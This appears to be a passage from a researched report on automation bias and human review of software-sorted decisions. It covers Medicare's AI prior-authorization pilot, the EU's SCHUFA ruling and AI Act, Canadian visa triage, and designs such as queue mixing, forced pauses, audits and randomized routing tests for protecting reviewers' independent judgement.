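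Hanson explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that Medicare's usual contractors, by contrast, are paid for the cost of their reviews. Hanson also reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in May 2026 that the notice launching the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies. The clinicians who must review refusals work for those companies, so having a person make each refusal does not give the decision to Medicare's own staff.

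In July the Senate voted 46–50 against considering a proposal to repeal the pilot. The temporary spending law that left the pilot running expires on 11 December 2026, which gives opponents of the pilot another chance to stop it.

### Refusals and delays in the first months

Much of what the public knows about the pilot's performance comes from a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit that EFF filed against CMS in March 2026. EFF published about 1,000 pages of records in September and over 800 more on 27 October, in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026). In early December, EFF's case page listed contracts, status reports, doctors' complaints and the vendors' applications. EFF had also asked for any tests of the software for accuracy or bias, but the page listed none.

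According to EFF, a CMS status report shows that two vendors refused more than 20,000 requests in the pilot's first three months. One of them, Virtix Health in Washington, refused more requests than it approved, a far higher refusal rate than in ordinary insurance. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that insurers in three large markets refused at least one in eight standard requests in 2025. But the pilot covers only services that CMS already suspected were overused, so a higher refusal rate does not by itself show that clinicians were too harsh.

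CMS also had doubts, and between January and March it wrote to four of the six vendors about the problems in the table. The table comes from Hanson's account of the letters and replies.

| State and vendor | Problem that CMS raised | Vendor's written reply |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey, Genzeon | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most of the causes |
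| Arizona, Zyter | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Said the problems were technical and did not affect clinical review |
| Washington, Virtix Health | Blank or incomplete letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" | None in the released records |
| Ohio, Innovaccer | Online portal still not working after an extended deadline | None in the released records |

Virtix has since acknowledged procedural problems, according to OPB's *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (2026). The letters suggest that CMS was supervising its vendors, and it threatened to withhold payment from Innovaccer. The letters do not show how many patients went without treatment they needed.

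Evidence about delays is more extensive. One request went unanswered for 83 days. In an April letter, the Office of Sen. Cantwell (2026) said that doctors in Washington state were waiting 15 to 20 days for decisions that CMS had promised within 72 hours. A survey of 16 hospitals there found that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to be completed in about two weeks.

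*Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes an Oklahoma cattle farmer, Bill Curry, who had been getting regular spinal injections for several years. In February he arrived for one and learned that he now needed approval. He had to come back about a month later, and spent ten hours on the road in total.

Software that cannot refuse requests can still cause this kind of harm, because the patient goes without treatment while a request waits, and no clinician has to take responsibility for the wait. Approve-only software is supposed to shorten the queue, but it can only do that if the rest of the system works.

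About a month before the launch in Ohio, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Automatic approval was safer for patients who needed treatment, but not for Medicare's budget or for patients whose injections were unnecessary. Despite this plan, doctors were still complaining of long waits in March. One had waited more than six weeks for a tracking number, which a separate Medicare system generates and doctors must include on the bill.

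The pilot seems to have reduced the use of the treatments it targets. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett that compared the six states with others over the first six months. Spinal steroid injections fell by about 15% and the other targeted services by about 20%, with no significant change in services outside the pilot. These figures cover patients with all kinds of insurance, so the fall among Medicare patients may have been larger.

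CMS can reasonably count this drop in use as progress if most of the procedures no longer performed were wasteful. But use would also fall if clinicians refused sound requests, patients gave up waiting, or doctors stopped requesting approval. The study counted only the procedures performed, so it cannot show which patients would have benefited from the others.

### What appeals can show

Critics of insurers often cite the share of appeals that succeed. About 12% of refusals in Medicare Advantage led to an appeal in 2023, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded, according to Center for Medicare Advocacy figures in Pain News Network's *Medicare Pilot Program Will Use AI*. This doesn't show that insurers get more than 80% of all refusals wrong, because most refusals were not appealed.

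That conclusion does not follow, because patients and doctors are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. An appeal can also succeed because the doctor supplies a document that was missing the first time. The original refusal may then have been correct on the evidence available.

The share of all refusals that are wrong has two parts:

wrong refusals = (share appealed × share of those that are wrong) + (share not appealed × share of those that are wrong)

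12% of refusals are appealed, and 80% of those appeals succeed. If every successful appeal corrects a mistake, 9.6% of all refusals (0.12 × 0.80) are mistakes corrected on appeal. Nobody observes how many of the unappealed refusals were wrong. The error rate across all refusals would be 9.6% if every unappealed refusal were right, and 80% if unappealed refusals were wrong as often as appealed ones.

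Auditors can narrow this range by checking both appealed and unappealed refusals. A 2022 report by the health department's inspector general found that 13% of refused requests in Medicare Advantage met Medicare's rules and should have been approved. Combined with the appeal figures above, that would mean about 4% of the refusals nobody appealed were wrong. The estimate is rough because the figures come from different years, but it suggests that the success rate of appeals greatly overstates the share of refusals that are wrong.

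A low number of appeals doesn't prove that decisions are good either. West Virginia's Medicaid agency, which insures people on low incomes, received 45,993 standard prior authorization requests and 81 appeals in 2025. The agency reversed its decision in 68 of the appeals, or 84%, according to the West Virginia Bureau for Medical Services' *CMS Prior Authorization Metrics Report Output*. So few people appealed that this rate is almost no evidence of whether the other refusals were correct. Some of those patients may have had equally good cases but lacked the time to appeal, been too ill, or had no doctor willing to pursue the case.

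Appeals will be even less informative in the WISeR pilot. A doctor whose request is refused can appeal only after providing the treatment, without knowing whether Medicare will pay, and having the bill rejected. The appeal figures therefore leave out patients who never get the treatment. Resubmitted requests that succeed would be a better sign of mistakes in the first decision, although some succeed only because the doctor has added missing records.

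CMS does not appear to have published appeal figures for the pilot. In a June 2026 letter, members of Congress asked it for each state's appeal rate and the numbers of requests that vendors approved, refused and dismissed (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026). CMS's audits could be more useful than any of these figures, provided they include unchallenged refusals and CMS publishes the results for each vendor.

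### Whether clinicians would have refused anyway

Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites a Washington Post report that about 62% of requests in Texas received initial approval, and that the rate rose to 84% after physicians reviewed the rest. Physicians therefore reviewed about 38 of every 100 requests, approving 22 and refusing 16.

These figures could mean two different things. If software made the initial approvals, the physicians approved 58% of the requests they reviewed, which would be good evidence that they did not treat a missing approval as an instruction to refuse. If clinicians had already refused the 38 requests, the later physicians reversed more than half of those refusals, and the initial reviews were either careless or based on incomplete records.

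Even on the first reading, the figures can't show whether the physicians would have refused the same 16 requests if all 100 had reached them unsorted. Testing that would require giving clinicians the same requests with and without software sorting them first. The published records contain no such comparison. They also don't show how many requests software approved alone or how long clinicians spent on the others.

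In October 2024 a Senate investigations subcommittee reported on requests to UnitedHealthcare's Medicare Advantage plans for care after a hospital stay, such as time in a nursing home. The company refused 10.9% of these requests in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022, while it was automating parts of its review process. Automated sorting of requests may have made its reviewers stricter, but so may a change in company policy. The 2020 rate could also have been unusually low, because insurers had relaxed some of their requirements early in the pandemic.

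## When the law treats the sorting as the decision

If software sorts a case and a person then signs the refusal, a court may have to decide which of them made the decision. Texas bans software from making an insurance refusal even "partly", but the ban leaves that question open. European judges have come closer to answering it. Since a 2023 ruling, they can treat a program's output as the decision even when somebody else formally decides afterwards.

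### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with that person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The person must still be able to give their side, contest the result and have a human step in.

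Article 22 makes no exception for favourable decisions. If software alone granted a residence permit, that decision would have legal effects, so on a literal reading a European immigration office would probably need a law authorising it. But the regulation's examples are automatic refusals of credit and automated recruitment, and few people would complain about a decision in their favour.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has narrowed the exemption that the word "solely" seems to give any decision a person signs. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores people on how likely they are to repay a loan. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld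 the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It said its clients made the actual decisions. When the data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint, she went to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another party "draws strongly" on the score. The judges held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a probability about someone. The credit agency SCHUFA's calculation was fully automated, and it affected people significantly because the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

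The judges also wanted to close a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank could not explain it either because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA produced the score.

The ruling depends heavily on those facts. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, notes that it was not obvious that a score is a decision, and that the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders use scores. A score that lenders only glanced at might not count as a decision.

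### Whether a missing approval would count

Suppose a European visa office used approve-only software like Canada's, and it marked a file "not approved automatically". One could reasonably argue that this label is an automated decision about the applicant, because the software produces it from personal data with nobody involved, and it means a longer wait and a full assessment. Sorting may also raise the applicant's risk of refusal, as in the earlier worked example. The applicant would face the same gap as SCHUFA's borrower if the officer who signed a refusal did not know the sorting rules and so could not explain them.

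The argument that sorting is not itself the decision is stronger when the software gives only a label. A low SCHUFA score nearly always led to refusal, but the reviewer in the worked example refuses fewer than half of the queue, and IRCC's officers approve most forwarded visitor-record applications. The label also sends the applicant to a person, which is the protection Article 22 is meant to secure. The CJEU was also worried about a score passing from one organisation to another, whereas a visa office that runs its own software holds the sorting rules, even if its officers do not know them.

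A court should be careful with refusal statistics. When software can only approve, everyone whom officers refuse is someone the software did not approve, even if the officers ignored the routing completely. The CJEU relied on a different figure, the share of low-scoring people whom banks turned down. That figure can also mislead, because a careful officer would refuse every file in a queue that held only bad ones.

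A bare label would therefore probably not meet the SCHUFA standard if officers approve a good share of the queue. The case for treating the sorting as the decision would be much stronger if each file arrived with a risk tier or draft refusal that officers nearly always followed. If a European insurer's doctors signed refusals in batches, as Cigna's reportedly did, a court would have good grounds to treat the software's flag as the decision.

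### The Supervisor's presumption of automation

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, criticises several common assumptions about human oversight in its paper *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). One is that automation does not influence human judgement. The EDPS replies that software has often selected the relevant data and narrowed the options before the person begins, and it cites the mammogram experiment in which wrong suggestions misled radiologists.

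The EDPS argues that a decision supervised by a human is still automated in effect if the person accepts an output mainly because a system produced it. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers made the final decision about custody or rehabilitation but often followed the rating. This is weaker evidence than the mammogram experiment, because officers would often agree with an accurate tool anyway.

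Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants "a presumption of automation by default". The organisation would treat the system as if it were deciding alone and design its oversight accordingly, for example with an interface that prompts reviewers to think critically. The EDPS says it is not interpreting the law or claiming that every recommendation system makes decisions.

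A visa office that adopted this presumption would supervise its software as if the software had refused everyone in the queue for an officer. That would be excessive if officers approve most of those people, but the office would at least have to check whom the software was failing to approve.

### What the AI Act requires on automation bias

Two articles of the EU's AI Act are meant to protect the reviewer's judgement in advance. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, which include many used in migration, education and credit scoring. It requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, and to enable those people to "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

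Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, write that the Act is, to their knowledge, the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They fear that providers will think they can meet the duty by adding a warning to the manual. Skitka's experiments suggest that a warning would do little, since even a full explanation of the bias only partly protected people. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 should require measures that actually reduce the bias, since it demands effective oversight.

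The Act also places its explicit duty concerning automation bias on the provider, who has less control over the causes than the deployer. The provider can improve the screen and the instructions, but the deployer decides how many files each officer handles and how much time the officer gets. Laux and Ruschemeier infer from the general wording of Article 26 that deployers have a duty concerning automation bias too.

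Enforcement would be harder still, because a single wrong refusal could come from automation bias, carelessness or an honest difference of opinion. An investigator would usually need many decisions to show a pattern. Re-creating the work as an experiment would be slow and expensive. The investigator would also need to know the right answers, and people can disagree about those even when the numbers are clear.

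Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from hiring in which software invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's fairness minimum of 80%. The person overseeing the system might still consider the selection fair, and EU discrimination law does not bind them to the provider's figure.

For now, Laux and Ruschemeier consider expert testimony the only workable form of proof. An expert could examine what staff were told about automation bias, or use time stamps to see how long they spent on each decision. Time stamps would show that a doctor spent 1.2 seconds on a claim, but not that an officer who reads every file carefully has become stricter because of what the queue usually contains.

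It is also unclear what Article 14 would mean for an officer who sees no score. The only output is the absence of an approval, and the officer would have to recognise that they might be relying on it.

The Act lets providers exempt a system in a listed area if they themselves judge that it poses no significant risk. Laux and Ruschemeier object that the criteria for this judgement ignore automation bias. Providers cannot exempt systems that profile people, so a tool that sorts visa applicants by their personal details would probably not qualify.

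Meeting the AI Act's requirements would not settle who made the decision under the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the CJEU looked at the whole process of granting a loan. A refusal could therefore be an automated decision under Article 22 even if the loan officer fully understood automation bias.

### Delays, amendments and the British test

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the new starting dates as 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) for stand-alone systems, including those used in migration, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

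The delay is partly because the technical standards are late. Laux and Ruschemeier had hoped that those standards would include guidance on automation bias, by referring to the latest research on it. The amending law also relaxes a general duty on training. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now only have to take measures to support that knowledge.

Article 22 may change too. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR on 19 November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that they would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. National governments then appeared to drop that change from an early draft of their own version, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). They agreed their position on the whole package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*,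 2026). The privacy group noyb has analysed more than 1,000 European Parliament amendments on data protection and privacy (*Ranking*). Until the Council and Parliament agree on a text, Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling stand.

Britain has already replaced its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act permits most automated decisions that significantly affect people, but sets tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

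A reviewer who signs refusals without reading them would surely fail the British test. A visa officer who studies each queued file would probably pass, even if the sorting had made the officer harsher, because the test depends on the person's part in the decision, not on whether they would have decided differently without the software.

### Applicants who cannot see the sorting

People can't contest an automated decision unless they know there was one. Das and colleagues at the University of Toronto compared what the Canadian government publishes about its visitor-visa software with what applicants know about it. The published material they used was the department's impact assessment and a peer review of the model. The assessment asks 65 questions about risk, but only nine call for a long written answer.

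To study the applicants' side, the researchers collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration, the oldest from June 2021. A program grouped the posts into 42 topics, three of which were specific to visitor visas: reasons for refusal, waiting times, and when and how to apply. The researchers closely analysed the posts on these three topics, which made up about 5% of the total, or roughly 160 posts.

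The peer reviewers had praised the model as transparent because it is a decision tree. Applicants see neither the tree nor its rules, so they guess. One person posted about a friend who had declared 1,500 Canadian dollars for a planned layover of about four hours in Canada. The friend's refusal letter cited insufficient finances. "Is this not enough?" the poster asked. In such discussions, other users suggest showing proof of property or a letter from an employer.

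Das and colleagues found two other gaps between the official account and the applicants'. Applicants wonder whether their nationality or an existing American visa affects how the department handles their file, but the assessment covers testing for gender bias and contains little about nationality. The assessment also rates the system as having "little to no impact" on people's rights and freedoms, while applicants describe delays and refusals that disrupt weddings, jobs and family care. One pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth but feared that another refusal would harm their future chances.

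People who post on these forums are not typical applicants, as the researchers acknowledge, and their posts rarely mention the software. The study therefore can't show that sorting caused anyone's refusal or delay, but it is better evidence of how little applicants can find out.

That ignorance also causes problems for the department. Secrecy about the rules is meant to prevent fraud, but it may encourage some. Das and colleagues suggest that applicants who guess at the criteria may misrepresent their circumstances to fit them, which gives officers more to verify and could slow later applications.

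Yameena Ansari, an immigration lawyer, told New Canadian Media that applicants have no formal way to challenge how the software classified them. The records they can obtain do not plainly show whether automated triage played a part. IRCC replied that refused applicants receive written reasons and can ask it to reconsider.

Cassandra Fultz, another immigration lawyer, argues that the source of a refusal hardly matters, because Canadian law requires reasons that respond to the evidence whether or not software shaped them. That requirement helps an applicant whose evidence was ignored. It helps less with a borderline file, where an officer could give adequate reasons for either decision. To show that sorting had changed the decision, the applicant would need to know that the software had not approved the file, and how officers treat similar unsorted files. An applicant cannot investigate that,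 though the department could do so with its own records.

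## Ways to protect and measure independent judgement

An organisation can protect its reviewers' judgement by changing which cases reach them, what they see and how long they have. Most of these changes take staff time, which the software was supposed to save.

### Mixing approvable cases into the queue

Reviewers can infer less from being handed a file if the queue also contains files that the software would have approved. The office picks these at random from the automatic path and leaves them unmarked. The number it needs is:

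files to add = (bad files in the queue ÷ target share) − files already in the queue

In the worked visa example, 1,800 of the 3,800 queued applications (47%) should be refused. To lower that share to 30%, the office must add 2,200 sound applications (1,800 ÷ 0.30 − 3,800), which gives officers 58% more files to read. In practice it would need more, because it can't tell which automatic approvals are sound. About 3% of them are mistakes in the example, so the office would have to add about 2,465 at random, or 65% more files.

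The table shows what happens under the same two-curve model if officers adjust fully to the new mix.

| | Original queue | With 2,200 sound files added |
|---|---|---|
| Share that merits refusal | 47% | 30% |
| Sound applicants from the original queue whom officers refuse | 412 | 189 |
| Added sound applicants whom officers refuse | None | 207 |
| Bad applications that officers approve | 447 | 768 |

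Mixing cuts the risk by more than half for sound applicants whom the software did not recognise as sound, but officers now refuse 207 people whom the software would have approved. The office could prevent most of those refusals by letting an automatic approval stand unless a second officer also wants to refuse.

The rise in wrongful approvals is harder to avoid. Mixing makes a file's place in the queue less informative, and that information is useful when officers have evidence that the software lacked. If they have only the same file as the software, mixing mostly stops them from counting the same weakness twice.

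The model also assumes that the added files are as hard to judge as the others. Files that software approves tend to look straightforward, so officers would probably refuse fewer than 207 of them. Officers might also learn to recognise the added files and stay suspicious of the others.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) already mixes a queue in this way. People who claim Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for those on low incomes, can ask for an advance before their first payment. A model sends the requests with the highest risk of fraud to staff, while requests that no fraud check flags are approved automatically. According to the *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a record DWP published in December 2025, the department mixes these referrals with requests from a control group "to mitigate against human bias". Staff are not shown a risk rating or told that the model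 sent the request.

When the model flags a request and staff then approve it, the claimant waits a median of one day longer than claimants who are approved automatically. The delay is short, but it can matter to someone who needs the money for food. The record includes no test of whether the blending changes what staff decide.

### Hiding scores and tiers

Hiding the software's output removes a source of anchoring. In an experiment on tutoring decisions, *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that when the AI was wrong, people who saw no suggestion chose its wrong answer less often than people who saw one. Adding the AI's written reasoning made people follow its mistakes more often, while highlighting parts of the text made no clear difference. If an office has to show officers some of the AI's output, it would therefore do better to highlight a passage than to display a draft reason for refusal.

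The cost is that reviewers also lose the software's help when it is right, and the routing signal remains.

For work permits, where officers do see the triage result, IRCC's user manual says the triage groups "provide no guidance whatsoever on client risk level". But the sorting rules take account of known admissibility concerns, such as a security or criminal issue, so the groups must carry some information about risk, and an experienced officer could notice this despite the manual. IRCC could hide the groups from officers and still use them to assign files to suitable officers. It could keep the rest of the spreadsheet, which saves officers from searching for key facts.

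### Deciding before seeing the advice

A reviewer who must record a judgement before seeing the software's answer can't simply adopt it. In the West Point experiment, everyone answered before getting advice, and people seldom gave up a correct answer when the advice was bad. But there was no comparison group that saw the advice first, so we can't tell whether answering first made the difference.

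Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, made the comparison with 199 people recruited online. Participants saw photographs of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and picked a replacement for it. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which named the wrong ingredient. Some people saw the suggestion and an explanation at once. Others faced one of three obstacles: they had to decide first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button if they wanted to see the suggestion. The table covers the choice of ingredient and groups the three obstacles together.

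| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Obstacle before suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | No suggestion | 64% | 48% |

The AI's suggestions raised overall accuracy from 42% to about 56%, and an office that hid them would lose that benefit. The obstacles helped people catch more of the AI's mistakes, but people with no AI still did far better on the questions the AI got wrong. The three obstacles did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment provides no evidence that committing to an answer works better than a forced pause.

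People rated the designs with obstacles as more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64). They also liked and trusted them slightly less, though those differences could be due to chance. Across all the designs, people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. If an office chose its software by asking officers which version they preferred, it could easily end up with the least protective one.

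*Is That Clear?* (2026) notes that earlier research found the same conflict. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans for writing tasks. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance most, without making the work feel harder. But participants found it more helpful to be asked how the result would change if a step in the plan were different. Using both prompts together did not help more and may have been worse.

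Buçinca and colleagues did not report how long people took to decide. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) gives some idea of the extra time needed, although it tested designs that made people weigh evidence rather than answer first. People took about 41 seconds to make an estimate with a plain recommendation and 52 to 57 seconds with evidence to consider. For visa officers who average under two minutes per application, even a 30-second pause would add at least a quarter to the time spent on each one.

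The benefit also depends on the reviewer. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding thinking got both choices right 11% of the time with an obstacle, compared with 2% without one. For everyone else, the figures were 6% and 3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Even an officer who commits to an answer first still knows, before opening the file, that the software did not approve it.

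### The PRAIM study of breast screening

The PRAIM study tested a version of this remedy in German breast screening, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram independently and a group of radiologists discusses any that at least one of them finds suspicious. The study followed 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023 (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*).

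The software, made by the company Vara, tagged mammograms as "normal" in the radiologists' worklist when it classified them as clearly unsuspicious. Radiologists still read these. When it classified a mammogram as highly suspicious, it displayed an alert only after a radiologist had judged the mammogram normal. The alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

Radiologists saw this alert 2,233 times and changed their assessment 1,077 times, or 48%. Because of those changes, the clinics recalled 541 women for more tests, and 204 of them had cancer, which is 12% of all the cancers found in the group screened with the software. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the other radiologist might have caught some of them. Nobody yet knows how many women had cancer in the 1,156 cases where radiologists rejected the alert.

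The comparison between the two groups is harder to interpret because radiologists chose whether to use the software for each mammogram, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the mammograms tagged "normal" with the software and then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because that program had better tools for studying suspicious images. This left a larger share of the cancers in the comparison group and would have made the software look worse than it was.

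Eisemann and colleagues therefore abandoned their planned analysis and instead estimated how likely each pair of radiologists was to use the software on mammograms with the tag and on those without it. They gave the most weight to mammograms that were about equally likely to be in either group. In simulations, this was the only method they considered that removed the bias and still gave precise enough results.

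| Per 1,000 women | With software | Without software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, radiologists using the software found 17.6% more cancers (plausible range 5.7% to 30.8%) and recalled about as many women. The researchers also ran a placebo analysis, which should show no effect if the method is sound, and found a difference of only 0.8%.

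The increase in cancers found appears with and without the adjustment, and the alerts could directly explain it. The recall result is less certain because it depends on the adjustment, which turned a clearly higher rate into a slightly lower one. The method also can't correct for unrecorded factors that influenced a radiologist's choice. Some of the researchers work for Vara.

The "normal" tag itself may have influenced radiologists. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged mammograms and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. The tagged ones were presumably easier, but Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the tag may reduce false alarms partly through automation bias. Radiologists still found 20 cancers among the 154,891 tagged mammograms in the software group. At the average of 39 seconds each, one radiologist reading them all would spend about 84 hours per cancer found.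 The researchers calculate that if nobody had read the tagged mammograms, the software group would still have had 16.7% more cancers found and 15% fewer recalls than the comparison group.

An approve-only visa system could use the same kind of alert in the applicant's favour. After an officer decided to refuse, the software could highlight evidence for approval and prompt the officer to look again. It would never recommend a refusal, and it would help qualified applicants when they most need it. Alerts would have to be rare, because officers who saw one at every refusal would soon learn to dismiss them. In PRAIM, radiologists saw an alert in fewer than 1% of examinations.

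### Auditing the automatic path

Checking a random sample of automatic approvals guards against mistakes that no reviewer would otherwise see. Similarly, American laboratories that examine cervical smears have long had to re-examine at least 10% of the cases their staff judged negative, including some chosen at random and some from women at higher risk. IRCC makes a similar check on visitor visas.

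In the visa example, a 10% audit would mean reading 620 extra files, which adds 16% to the officers' work. It would turn up about 20 wrongful approvals, enough to estimate that between 2% and 5% of all automatic approvals were mistaken. Finding rare mistakes takes much larger samples. If one in 1,000 cleared chest X-rays were abnormal, a sample of 620 would more likely than not contain none, and a hospital would need to check about 3,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

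Auditors also need protection from routing signals. *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports* describes a Polish audit of 613 smears that laboratories had reported as normal in women who were later diagnosed with invasive cervical cancer. An expert who knew this would look very hard for abnormal cells, so the organisers mixed in 1,226 randomly chosen smears to hide which ones were suspected misses. But laboratories refused or were unable to hand over some slides, and the final analysis covered only 61% of the suspected misses. An office that audits itself should keep the power to obtain every file in the sample.

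The same files can be used for both auditing and mixing. If the visa office added 2,465 randomly chosen files from the automatic path to its queue, officers would check some of the software's approvals and could also infer less from a file being in the queue. About 80 of the added files would be wrongful approvals.

### Caseload limits and second readers

A limit on caseload gives reviewers time to look beyond the software's output. In the United States, one person may examine at most 100 cervical smear slides a day. Under the rules, this is an absolute maximum, not a target, and supervisors must set a limit for each worker and reassess it every six months. Paxton (2010), in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, traces the cap to a 1987 newspaper report on "Pap mills", laboratories that gave their staff an incentive to rush.

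Paxton adds that the limit began to loosen, not always in a clear way, once laboratories adopted partly automated screening. Visa offices would face a similar difficulty, because a daily limit set for a mix of easy and hard files is too high once software has removed the easy ones.

The evidence that more time protects judgement is modest. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), which seems to analyse the same experiment as Rosbach and colleagues, found that pathology experts moved an average of 49% of the way to the AI's estimate without time pressure and 55% with it. A cap also doesn't change the mix of cases in the queue, and it is expensive because doubling the time for each file doubles the staff needed.

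Having a second officer read each refusal targets the harm more directly. In the visa example, officers who have adjusted to the queue refuse about 1,765 of the 3,800 applications, so the second readings would add 46% to the number of files read. If the office refused an application only when both officers agreed, and their mistakes were unrelated, wrongful refusals would fall from 412 to about 85, while wrongful approvals by officers would rise from 447 to about 783. Both changes would be smaller in practice, because two people reading the same file tend to make some of the same mistakes.

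The second officer can also guess that a colleague wants to refuse the applicant. To prevent this, the office could hide the first decision and send some approved files for a second reading as well.

### Why the usual figures mislead

Organisations often cite how frequently reviewers depart from the software as evidence of independence. IRCC, for example, reassures visitor-record applicants that officers approve most of the files its tool forwards. In the worked example, officers approve 77% of the queue if they keep the standard they used for the full pile, and 54% if they adjust to the queue. Both are majorities, so IRCC's statement would still be true if adjusting to the queue had doubled the officers' refusals.

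A high refusal rate can similarly make the software look more accurate than it is. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment, counts a referral as correct when a member of staff refuses the payment, so referrals that made staff more suspicious would raise the model's measured accuracy. DWP says the model is about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a random control group. This comparison is better evidence because staff don't know which requests the model selected. But staff who regarded every referral as suspect could still refuse too many people from both groups.

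DWP's savings figure has the same problem. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes a letter in which the department says the model directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff refused. Any wrongful refusals among them count as savings.

In a shadow comparison, an office runs the software in the background while people decide every case as usual, then checks how often their decisions match the software's. This is a sensible way to test the software before launch, but it can't show how it will affect the people deciding cases, because during the test none of them work from a queue the software has sorted.

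### A randomised test of routing

An office can measure the effect of routing by having some officers work without it. It would pick officers at random and give them a random share of all incoming applications. The software would score these applications and record what it would have done, but would neither approve any nor show the result. The other officers would work on the queue as usual. The office would then compare how the two groups treated the same kind of file:

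routing effect = refusal rate for files in the queue − refusal rate for unsorted files that the software would have queued

In the worked example this would be 46% − 23%, or 23 percentage points.

It would help explain the result to add a group of officers who receive the sorted queue without being told that software has sorted it. Comparing them with the officers who have unsorted files would show the effect of the mix of files, and any further difference among officers who know about the sorting would show the effect of knowing. The office should tell all officers in advance that it is running a test, but not which files they have.

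To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points, the office would need about 1,550 relevant files in each of the two main groups, assuming the files are independent. Only 38% of unsorted applications would have gone to the queue, so officers would have to read about 4,100 of them, including some 2,500 that the software could have approved. Those 2,500 applicants would wait longer because of the test. They need not face extra refusals if the office requires a second officer to agree to any refusal.

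A higher refusal rate in the queue could mean that officers have become too harsh or that they are catching more bad applications. Senior officers could settle this by judging a sample of files from each group without knowing which group a file came from or what the first officer decided.

### When other cases contaminate the trial

Mixing unsorted files into every officer's normal work would be simpler, but an officer who spends most of the day on the queue would probably judge those files by the standard they had learned from it. The two refusal rates would then look similar even if sorting had made the officer much stricter.

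Raji and Liu analyse this problem for courts in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025). Most trials assume that what happens in one case does not affect the decision in another. In the Dane County trial, a single judge decided every case and saw the risk assessment in half of them. A judge who wants to be consistent might ignore an assessment that is missing half the time but use one that is always available.

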